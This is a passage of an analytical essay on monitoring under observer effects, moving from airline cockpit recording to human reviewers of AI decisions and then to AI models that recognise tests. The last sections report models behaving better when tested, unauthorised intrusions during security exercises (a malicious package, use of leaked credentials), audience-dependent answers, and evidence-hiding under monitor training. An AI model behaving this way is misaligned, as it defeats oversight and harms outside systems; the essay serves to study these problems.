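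EOFDM recommends combining flight data with other sources, including interviews and surveys, and using the data to follow up crew reports. If one crew reports a problem, an analyst can search the whole fleet's recordings for it. One report about a confusing approach could lead the analyst to hundreds of flights where pilots had the same problem but didn't think it worth reporting.

### Cameras and voice recorders

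Continuous recording could capture the checklists and callouts that flight data leave out. If a camera recorded every flight, there would also be no unobserved flights that might differ from the audited ones. Crews might behave differently than they did before cameras were installed, but the recordings would show how they fly now.

No major aviation authority requires cockpit image recorders on transport airplanes, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026). The board recommended them in 2003 after investigating the crash of Swissair Flight 111. It closed the file in March 2026 because it considered further progress unlikely. It judged the remaining risk low because investigators have other recorded data.

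Most of the debate over cockpit cameras has been about investigating accidents. NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* argues that video would have been extremely helpful in establishing what crews did before crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. El Financiero's *¿Deberían los aviones tener cámaras en la cabina?* (2026) says the debate reopened after a pilot attacked a colleague on a FlyDubai Boeing 737, which lost more than 14,000 feet in less than 30 seconds. A camera could help explain such an event, but an attack is very different from a habit that has spread through a fleet.

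The best test of what cameras add is a simulator trial reported in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *The Effectiveness of Image Recorder Systems in Accident Investigations* (2006). Volunteer pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator flew four scenarios that could lead to serious incidents, while cameras, a voice recorder and a flight data recorder ran. German investigators first analysed only the voice and flight data, and French investigators only the images. Each team then received the data it had not seen and reconsidered its conclusions.

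Images could reveal things the other recorders might miss, such as a blank instrument display, smoke in the cockpit, or a pilot trying and failing to fix a problem. But images used alone could mislead investigators, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority found cameras less useful than some accident investigators had suggested. Four scenarios are also a very small sample. For monitoring, the most relevant benefit is that images can show failed attempts to fix a problem, which normal flight data cannot.

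A US test gave more encouraging technical results. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, investigators derived more than 50 parameters, equivalent to flight recorder data, from video recorded in a King Air, a small turboprop. Deriving data from video would help most on aircraft without a good data recorder. Airliners already record such values, so airlines would want cameras mainly to see what the crew was doing.

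Pilots have objected to cockpit image recorders for more than 20 years. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, argued in *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004) that the benefits of video were "vastly overrated", that better tools existed and that legal protection was inadequate, especially abroad. Pilots also felt that the industry had broken its word before. HeraldNet's *Pilots fight cockpit cameras* reports that when they accepted voice recorders in the 1960s, they understood that only accident investigators would use the tapes. In 1989 a news programme played the recording from Delta Flight 1141, which had crashed on takeoff at Dallas–Fort Worth.

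The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2025), which advised the FAA and included operators, manufacturers and unions, listed other leaks, among them the recording from Germanwings Flight 9525. It opposed any requirement for cameras in airline cockpits. It feared, among other things, that employers would use video to punish crews who had not been in an accident, which could happen if airlines used cameras for routine monitoring. It also pointed out that crews fly to countries where US protections don't apply and prosecutors might use the video against them.

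The leaks are strong evidence that promises about recordings can fail. The committee's claim that monitoring makes people worse at complex tasks is harder to assess for pilots. The committee took this claim from the UK trial, whose summary states only that cameras may affect a crew's behaviour. The trial could not measure this effect because it compared different recorders rather than filmed and unfilmed crews.

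For airlines, the rulemaking committee preferred equipment that records the cockpit displays and the switches pilots press to cameras. This would protect privacy much better, but it could not show whether the crew had read the checklist before moving the switches. The committee did support cameras and audio recorders on helicopters used for charter and air-taxi work, so its position on airlines reflects a judgement about costs and benefits there rather than a view that cockpit video is useless.

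An airline could learn a good deal from audio alone. Anyone who had listened to a few of the Bedford crew's earlier flights could probably have noticed that the pilots did not read their checklists aloud. This would not have been easy at the time, because recorders kept so little sound. FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* describes a plan to replace the two-hour requirement with a 25-hour one, partly because recorders often overwrote the sound before investigators could retrieve it. An auditor could then choose among several flights, but pilots would also have more recorded private conversation to worry about.

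### Keeping safety data away from discipline

The inspection model also explains why pilots may distrust a recording that the airline has promised not to use against them. If q is the chance that the airline breaks its promise, the expected penalty for a recorded deviation is:

p × q × F

With continuous recording, p is close to 1. A pilot who thinks there is one chance in 1,000 of a broken promise, and values a lost career at $500,000, faces an expected penalty of $500, which is 50 times the $10 gained by reciting a checklist. So recording could change how pilots behave even if they consider the promise 99.9% reliable.

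Airlines try to reduce q by making a breach difficult. The gatekeeper can link data to names only for a limited period, and if the FAA has approved the programme, it protects pilots and airlines from enforcement based on the data. Existing law protects information from disclosure when operators submit it voluntarily, so the rulemaking committee recommended extending that protection to data from any monitoring programme that becomes mandatory.

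If monitoring is kept separate from discipline, a safety analyst may find a crew that repeatedly ignores a serious warning and be unable to tell the manager who could ground them. A strict rule lets the programme keep observing how everyone else behaves, but leaves that crew to the gatekeeper. An exception for the worst cases is safer in the short term, but every pilot then has to guess how serious a case must be to qualify. The airline can still deter violations with line checks and other evidence that it collects openly for that purpose.

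### Estimating what two sources both miss

An airline can estimate the total number of deviations on a set of flights by applying a method called capture–recapture to two lists of deviations from those flights. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second sample. If 40% of the second sample carry marks, they infer that the first catch contained about 40% of all the fish.

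Imagine that observers ride on 300 flights and list 40 deviations during approach, such as excess speed or late flaps. The recorder's software lists 60 on the same flights, and 24 deviations appear on both lists. The observers therefore found 24 of the recorder's 60, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the deviations, the total was 40 / 0.4 = 100. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of matches, the estimate is:

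N = n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 60 / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different deviations, and an estimated 24 more appear in neither. The estimated total of 100 has a 95% range of roughly 80 to 120 from chance alone.

To find the matches, someone has to link an observer's notes to a particular recording, which LOSA's anonymity prevents. A gatekeeper could make these links and give the airline only the three totals. Matching errors can change the estimate a great deal. If the gatekeeper missed 8 of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise to 150. Some airlines may already have suitable records, because the FAA suggests comparing flight data with onboard observations to check that the data are reliable.

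The estimate covers only flights with an observer, so the observer effect still applies. The recorder also runs on unobserved flights. If it finds 75 deviations per 300 of those flights, compared with 60 per 300 observed ones, crews seem to suppress 20% of recorded deviations when someone is watching. Dividing the estimate of 100 by 0.8 gives 125 per 300 unobserved flights, provided that crews suppress the deviations the recorder misses to the same degree.

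Capture–recapture also requires the two sources to miss things independently. They often won't, because a conspicuous deviation is easy for both to detect. In the next example, half of the 200 true deviations are conspicuous and half are subtle:

| | True number | Observers' list | Recorder's list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
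| All | 200 | 90 | 100 | 73 |

An analyst using only the totals would estimate 90 × 100 / 73 ≈ 123 deviations. The two lists contain 117 distinct deviations, so the analyst would conclude that only six were missing from both, when 83 were. Separate estimates for conspicuous and subtle deviations would add up to the correct total of 200. However, the estimate for subtle deviations depends on a single match, and a second match would cut it from 100 to 50.

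No such correction is possible for errors that neither source can detect. Suppose that in the original example, a pilot also said "checked" without looking at the altitude on another 50 occasions. The observer heard the right word and the recorder stored the right altitude, so neither list changes. The estimate is still 100, but the true number is 150. Observing ten times as many flights would narrow the range of uncertainty but leave the estimate too low.

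Crew reports could provide a third list, which an analyst could use to test whether two of the sources overlap more than they should. But pilots are unlikely to report omitting a glance if they did not know they had omitted it. To estimate how often that happens, the airline would need a source that can detect it, such as eye-tracking in a simulator. It would then have to check whether pilots look more carefully when they know their eyes are being tracked.

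## Monitoring the people who review AI decisions

Many organisations let software propose decisions, such as refusing an insurance claim or deleting files from a company's server, and require a person to approve or reject them. The review is nominal if the person approves without examining the case. This could easily become a habit, because most proposals are acceptable and approving them unread usually does no visible harm.

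An organisation can log at least four things about a reviewer's work:

| Logged figure | What it could reveal | How a reviewer could satisfy it without better judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Someone who approves everything | Reject a few harmless proposals |
| Override rate (how often the reviewer replaces the software's answer) | Someone who never disagrees with the software | Make trivial changes |
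| Time per case | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file | Leave the case open until the minimum time has passed |
| Written reasons | Whether the reviewer can point to facts in the case | Paste a stock phrase, or have an AI model write one |

Managers can improve these figures too. If a manager lets the software decide the easiest cases without review, the average review time per case will rise, and the override rate probably will too, even though nobody reviews the remaining cases any better.

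The log gives better evidence of bad review than of good review. Nobody can read a 30-page medical file in two seconds, so a two-second decision is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't read it, while a ten-minute decision is much weaker evidence that they did.

### How often programmers approve a coding agent's requests

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. The rise might reflect growing inattention, but more capable models would also give users fewer reasons to refuse.

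Anthropic believes that many users approve requests by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user who rejects nine dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as a careless user who rejects one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for single commands. They are evidently willing to disagree with the software. But a programmer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate does not prove that users are better at finding dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

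The approval rate also leaves out requests that users no longer see. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. If the most impatient users do this, the log covers more patient users and could make review look more careful than it is overall.

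### Extra care during an audit

Nobody seems to have measured whether people review AI decisions more carefully during an audit. It is reasonable to infer from hospitals and airlines that they do, since reading one more page is about as easy as washing one's hands one more time. If reviewers normally approved half their cases unread and avoided 40% of these lapses during an audit, a reduction similar to the estimates for hand washing, the auditor would find 30% of cases approved unread.

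Organisations can avoid much of this observer effect because the log runs continuously. An auditor can pick cases after the reviewer has decided them, as with random audits of cockpit recordings. If the organisation has announced an audit, it can compare the log for that week with the weeks before and after. If the average time per case rises from 90 seconds to 150 during the audit and then falls back, the reviewers were probably reacting to the audit, unless the cases were harder that week.

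Auditors also need to examine cases where the reviewer agreed with the software. Overrides attract attention because they involve disagreement, but nominal review produces agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a sample of the agreements and requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

### Cigna's doctors and the clock

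The best-known evidence on review times comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which checked whether each test or treatment was on a list of those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. PXDX was much simpler than a modern AI model, but the doctors had the same role as people who approve an AI system's decisions.

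Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used this system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At four minutes each, this would have taken her about four years of full-time work. Former employees said that the doctors did not see the patients' records, and one recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

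Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team that built PXDX, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Cigna may have had that right for many of the claims, but the refusals then depended on the list being right, since the doctors added no check of their own.

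Patients have sued Cigna in California. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted that three plaintiffs could not sue over PXDX, after Cigna presented evidence that it had not denied their claims. The rest of the case continues. In August 2026, the two sides reported in a joint filing in *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* (2026) that they were still collecting evidence and expected to argue into March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

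Reviewers could defeat a minimum review time, which seems an obvious response to 1.2-second decisions. Suppose an insurer required each case to stay open for at least 60 seconds. A doctor who opened 50 files at once, waited a minute and then denied them all would meet the requirement on every case and still have spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The insurer could detect this by adding up the times, since the log would contain 50 minutes of review for every minute that passed. A doctor who opened one file at a time and read the news while waiting would be harder to detect, because the only sign might be a cluster of review times just above 60 seconds.

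Reviewers may also face pressure to be fast. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) describe this in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*. Debby Day, a Cigna doctor, reviewed cases that nurses had prepared, in a process separate from PXDX. A monthly dashboard gave each type of case a "handle time", which was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna described this as the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood it as the maximum. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores exactly:

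score = (number of cases × handle time) / time worked

For a doctor with several types of case, the top line is the sum over all of them. Suppose a doctor works 100 hours in a month on cases allotted four minutes each, and spends six minutes on each. She completes 1,000 cases and scores 67%. Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required at least 70%, and told her she could lose her job if she failed to complete it. The doctor in the example could reach 70% by cutting her average to about 5 minutes 40 seconds, whether her decisions got better or worse.

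Day asked her managers how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell her. Cigna said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that it did not use the dashboard to evaluate doctors. But it also said managers might discuss the figure with a doctor who was far out of line with colleagues, and Day's manager had written that case volume was a factor in raises and bonuses. Cigna also argued that pressure for speed could not encourage denials, because approving every claim would be faster. Day and another former doctor disagreed, because nurses had already written the denial wording and the doctor only had to paste it in.

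### naviHealth's target for agreeing with an algorithm

Managers at naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, set a target for how closely patients' treatment had to follow an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with a database of six million other patients. Case managers gather the patient's records, run the algorithm and recommend either more care or an end to payment. A company doctor makes the final decision.

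Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained documents that set the case managers' goals. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' total time in nursing homes within 3% of the total that the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the margin fell to less than 1%. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for 10 patients, the case managers then had to keep the actual total under 101.

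A case manager could therefore extend one patient's stay, but had to shorten others to make up the time. Suppose each of the 10 patients is predicted to stay 10 days and one needs 16. The other nine would have to leave a combined five days early. This displacement between patients could happen even if the case manager judged the first patient's needs correctly.

Three former case managers told the reporters that supervisors focused on this number. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her goals, which included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth denied that it uses the tool to refuse care or gives employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, and that supervisors only looked into the reasons when someone missed it.

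The target also made the agreement rate much less informative. If case managers are free to disagree with the algorithm, a close match between predicted and actual stays is some evidence that it predicts well. Once their jobs may depend on the match, stays will be close to the predictions even if the predictions are poor. This is an inference from Goodhart's law, as the published documents do not include the distribution of stays needed to measure the effect.

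A quota in the opposite direction would also invite gaming. An organisation that suspects nominal review might require reviewers to override at least 5% of the software's decisions. A reviewer who handles 1,000 cases, 20 of which the software got wrong, could meet the quota by overriding 50 at random. On average, this would correct one mistake and introduce 49, raising the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 68, while the log would show that the reviewer had met the quota.

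An organisation can easily misread its own figures even when it has set no target. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a tool that the insurer UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021. Reviews became faster and the denial rate rose. In its minutes, the company attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Reviewers may instead have begun to accept the tool's suggestions without checking them. Either explanation would account for the faster reviews and extra denials, so the insurer would have needed to re-examine a sample of the cases to tell which was correct.

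UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review process. The subcommittee's staff did not establish that automation caused the increase, but they warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, even if the insurer uses the algorithm only to approve requests.

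A lawsuit may provide better evidence. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of the doctors its insurance documents had promised. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care, along with its internal AI review board's documents on the algorithm (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). The order did not settle whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In September 2026 the court was still moving deadlines for expert evidence.

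### What a click leaves out

A log can record that a reviewer clicked "approve" after 90 seconds, but not whether they understood the case. It may also record a decision the reviewer never made. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants, some with an AI assistant, checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. Each participant had 12 cases and up to 10 minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. The researchers could allow for this in an experiment, but in a working court the same rule would make overloaded reviewers appear to have approved requirements they had not finished checking.

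Overload is likely because software can produce cases much faster than people can read them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review exists in name only once the volume persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but simple arithmetic supports the argument. A team with 100 hours for 6,000 cases has one minute for each, even if its training manual requires more.

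Organisations can log which evidence a reviewer opened, which is more informative than how long the review took. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked draft briefs and could look up the figures in them. When told that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs in the first group and none in the second. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the error all 20 times they looked up a line that exposed it. For all 16 errors that got through, the reviewer had not looked up such a line.

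The reviewers in that experiment appear to have been AI models playing a role, so the numbers cannot be applied to people. The experiment still gives a reason to log whether reviewers open the evidence. If a claim depends on a blood test and the doctor never opened the result, the insurer knows that the doctor did not check it. If the insurer starts scoring doctors on this, they may learn to open the result without reading it.

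Another method is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's. The log then contains both answers, and a reviewer who often starts with a different answer but always changes it to match the software's is probably deferring to it. This takes longer because reviewers have to work through each case without the software's answer, and a reviewer in a hurry could enter a guess as the first answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the method because people tend to anchor on a recommendation they have already seen. It cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which an algorithm's risk score did not make people's decisions about pretrial cases more accurate.

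Checking a system that is usually right may be difficult even for people who try. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges working with an AI system that they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and describes giving such judges meaningful help as a non-trivial problem. A careful log of who opened what would therefore not by itself make their decisions good.

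### Seeded test cases

Airport security has long used a more direct test. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags it, a message appears saying that the threat was fictional. A message also appears if the screener misses it. Because the airport knows where the inserted threats are, it can count how many each screener detects.

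The projected images also make threats less rare. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The experiment did not test whether projected images help screeners at a working airport. The same effect is plausible when people review AI decisions, but *Counting the Bandages* could not test it, because its samples contained no faulty drafts at an error rate of 2% and only one at 5%.

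Anthropic has published the closest equivalent for AI review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect. The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check is a separate AI model that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for manual approval.

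Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that people stop reading after many harmless requests. But people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the decline could be due to which testers remained at that point.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not that the study concerned dangerous commands. An observer effect should have made them more careful, which suggests that real users could miss even more of these commands. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where deleting a file would do them no harm, and programmers may pay more attention to their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its product. The result is strong evidence that these testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but 13.6% is not a reliable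 estimate for programmers in general.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The seeded commands also allow a test of capture–recapture, the method of estimating what two sources both miss, because the true total is known. The people and the automated check both caught 137 commands. People alone caught six and the check alone caught 800, leaving 110 that both missed. An analyst who had only the two lists would estimate the total as:

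143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978

The two lists contain 943 distinct commands, so the analyst would conclude that 35 more were missing from both, less than a third of the true number. Such estimates are too low when the two sources tend to catch the same commands, as people and software did here.

Seeded cases may be easier to catch than real mistakes. In its earlier article, Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the seeded commands. The difference could have other causes, because the sample was small and the check had changed in the meantime. But many of the real cases depended on whether the user had given permission, which is harder to judge than whether a command is destructive.

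Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds, for example if the fictional patients always have the same few diagnoses. And they could catch every seed by rejecting everything, so an organisation has to measure how often they reject good proposals. It should be cautious about ranking individuals by how many seeds they catch. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch from 13 to 19 out of 20 seeds about 96% of the time, so a small difference between two people's scores is weak evidence that one is the better reviewer.

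Experience in aviation suggests using the results for training rather than punishment, since reviewers who expect discipline will probably concentrate on spotting the tests. This effect does not seem to have been measured in AI review. Giving each reviewer a single seeded case, as in the Anthropic study, produces a fair estimate for the group but reveals almost nothing about any one person, which may make the testing easier for staff to accept.

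### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Suppliers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

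Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cooley, a law firm, says the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator,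 AKOS, describes the amendment as mainly changing deadlines while keeping the Act's approach.

The Act does not require organisations to prove that their reviewers catch mistakes. Suppliers have to document the oversight measures they have designed, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or an acceptable approval rate, or requires anyone to test reviewers with seeded cases. An organisation could assign a trained and authorised person to a queue that allows two seconds per decision, and its paperwork might look complete. A regulator could still argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, and the logs would be good evidence. How strictly courts will interpret "effectively" will remain uncertain until the duties apply and cases reach them.

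### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Monitoring is in one respect easier for organisations that use AI than for airlines, because review software can log every decision, including the time, the files opened and the answer. A LOSA observer might see one flight in several thousand. If a habit like the Bedford crew's left any trace, it would be visible in the log in the first week.

The harder problem is knowing which decisions were right. Investigators could compare the Bedford crew's control checks with the aircraft's manual, but no manual states whether a particular 80-year-old needs 17 or 24 days in a nursing home. If a second doctor reviews the case without seeing the first decision and reaches a different one, either may be wrong. Suppose careful doctors agree on only 85% of such cases. A reviewer who agrees with the second doctor on 83% could then be nearly as good as anyone.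 One who agrees with the algorithm on 99% deserves a closer look, because a reviewer using independent judgment is unlikely to agree with the algorithm so much more often than with another doctor.

Appeals provide an outside judgement, but on very few cases. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose that a fifth of 300,000 denials were wrong and that wrongly denied patients were no more likely to appeal than others. There would be 15,000 appeals, of which 3,000 should succeed. An insurer that counted only successful appeals as errors would miss 57,000 wrongly denied claims and report an error rate of 1% when the true rate was 20%.

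Airlines also had to get pilots' consent before observing them, and the safeguards they agreed on keep pilots' names from managers. A review log normally names the reviewer, and at Cigna more than 70 doctors received a spreadsheet comparing their figures. An employer could appoint a gatekeeper, as airlines do, and give managers only team-level figures. Reviewers would then probably be more willing to admit that they have no time to read the files. That prediction is based on Shanghai Airlines' experience with event reports, and nobody appears to have tested it on people who review AI decisions.

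## Monitoring AI models and developers that know they are observed

Before releasing an AI model, developers give it test tasks and record what it does. Even with no observer present, the model may recognise the test from clues such as an invented company name or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If the model behaves better as a result, the test, like a line check, does not show how it normally behaves.

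### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers can show a model a transcript and ask how likely it is to come from a test. They can count how often the model mentions a test, unprompted, in the reasoning it writes before acting. They can also look for signs in the model's internal activity that it recognizes a test.

None of these methods is fully reliable. Asking a model about tests introduces the idea of a test, and the wording of the question can change the answer. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Models don't write down everything that influences them, and the tools that translate their internal activity into words sometimes produce false descriptions.

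In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models directly whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets were tests or real interactions. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's tests, used the second method. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. That figure can't be compared with Needham's score, because a model may be able to identify a test when asked but never mention it otherwise. Models have also changed a great deal since 2025, so both figures are a poor guide to current models.

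### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use. To estimate the error in a test result, researchers also need to know how much the recognition changes behaviour. Let a be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, t its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and u its rate when it thinks the task is real. The measured rate is:

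at + (1 − a)u

The same formula gives the rate on real tasks if a is instead the share of real tasks that the model mistakes for tests. Suppose three invented models each recognise 60% of tests and mistake 5% of real tasks for tests:

| Model | Misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test | Misbehaves when it thinks the task is real | Rate measured in tests | Rate on real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
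| Better behaved in tests | 2% | 10% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Unaffected | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bolder in tests | 10% | 2% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

The three test results are similar, but the first model misbehaves four times as often as the third in real use. The models have identical evaluation awareness, so a developer who measured only that could not tell them apart.

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to raise or lower that recognition and see what changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in 2025 while testing a training method meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some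 of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. This is good evidence of an observer effect in those models, though the suppression might also have disturbed something else.

### When models mistook real systems for a simulation

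Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside partner's test environments were misconfigured.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to break into a fictional company. The model reached the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. But one system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

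Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When the security scanners installed its package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

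One reason was that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence out of context. When Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model clearly made the same judgement after only 1% of the actions it took during the incident.

Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with edited evidence. When it strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the permitted environment in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked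 for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Mythos 5 also answered differently depending on who it expected to read the answer. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its ordinary answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Developers who interview a model after an incident may therefore have some of the same difficulty as a manager who interviews a crew.

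These experiments are limited because Anthropic started the reruns partway through a transcript, when the model was already pursuing its plan, and relied on AI models to grade most of the results. The other incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7's important mistake concerned permission. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

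A model in a cybersecurity exercise has a reason to be bolder when it thinks the target is fake. The third model in the table behaves this way, and if it mistook 80% of real tasks for tests instead of 5%, its rate of misbehaviour on real tasks would rise from 2.4% to 8.4%. Telling models that nothing in a test is real could therefore make them more dangerous when the test environment fails.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the test cannot establish what they would do to a real company.

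Records of real activity avoid this problem, but someone has to find the relevant events in them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access. A broader search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for a closer look and found no other incidents as serious. These searches looked for accidental internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after UK government testers had deliberately given it internet access.

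### Why training against a monitor can weaken it

Developers also use monitors, often separate AI models, that read a model's reasoning and actions and score how suspicious they look. If developers train the model by rewarding it when the monitor finds nothing wrong, it can earn the reward by behaving better or by leaving less evidence, and developers cannot tell from the score which it has done. Leaving less evidence is metric gaming, but the model need not intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever lowers the score.

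Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 of them. After training, the monitor flags only 10 tasks:

| | Tasks with cheating | Share the monitor catches | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| After, if the model mostly stops cheating | 11 | about 90% | 10 |
| After, if the evidence mostly disappears | 60 | about 17% | 10 |

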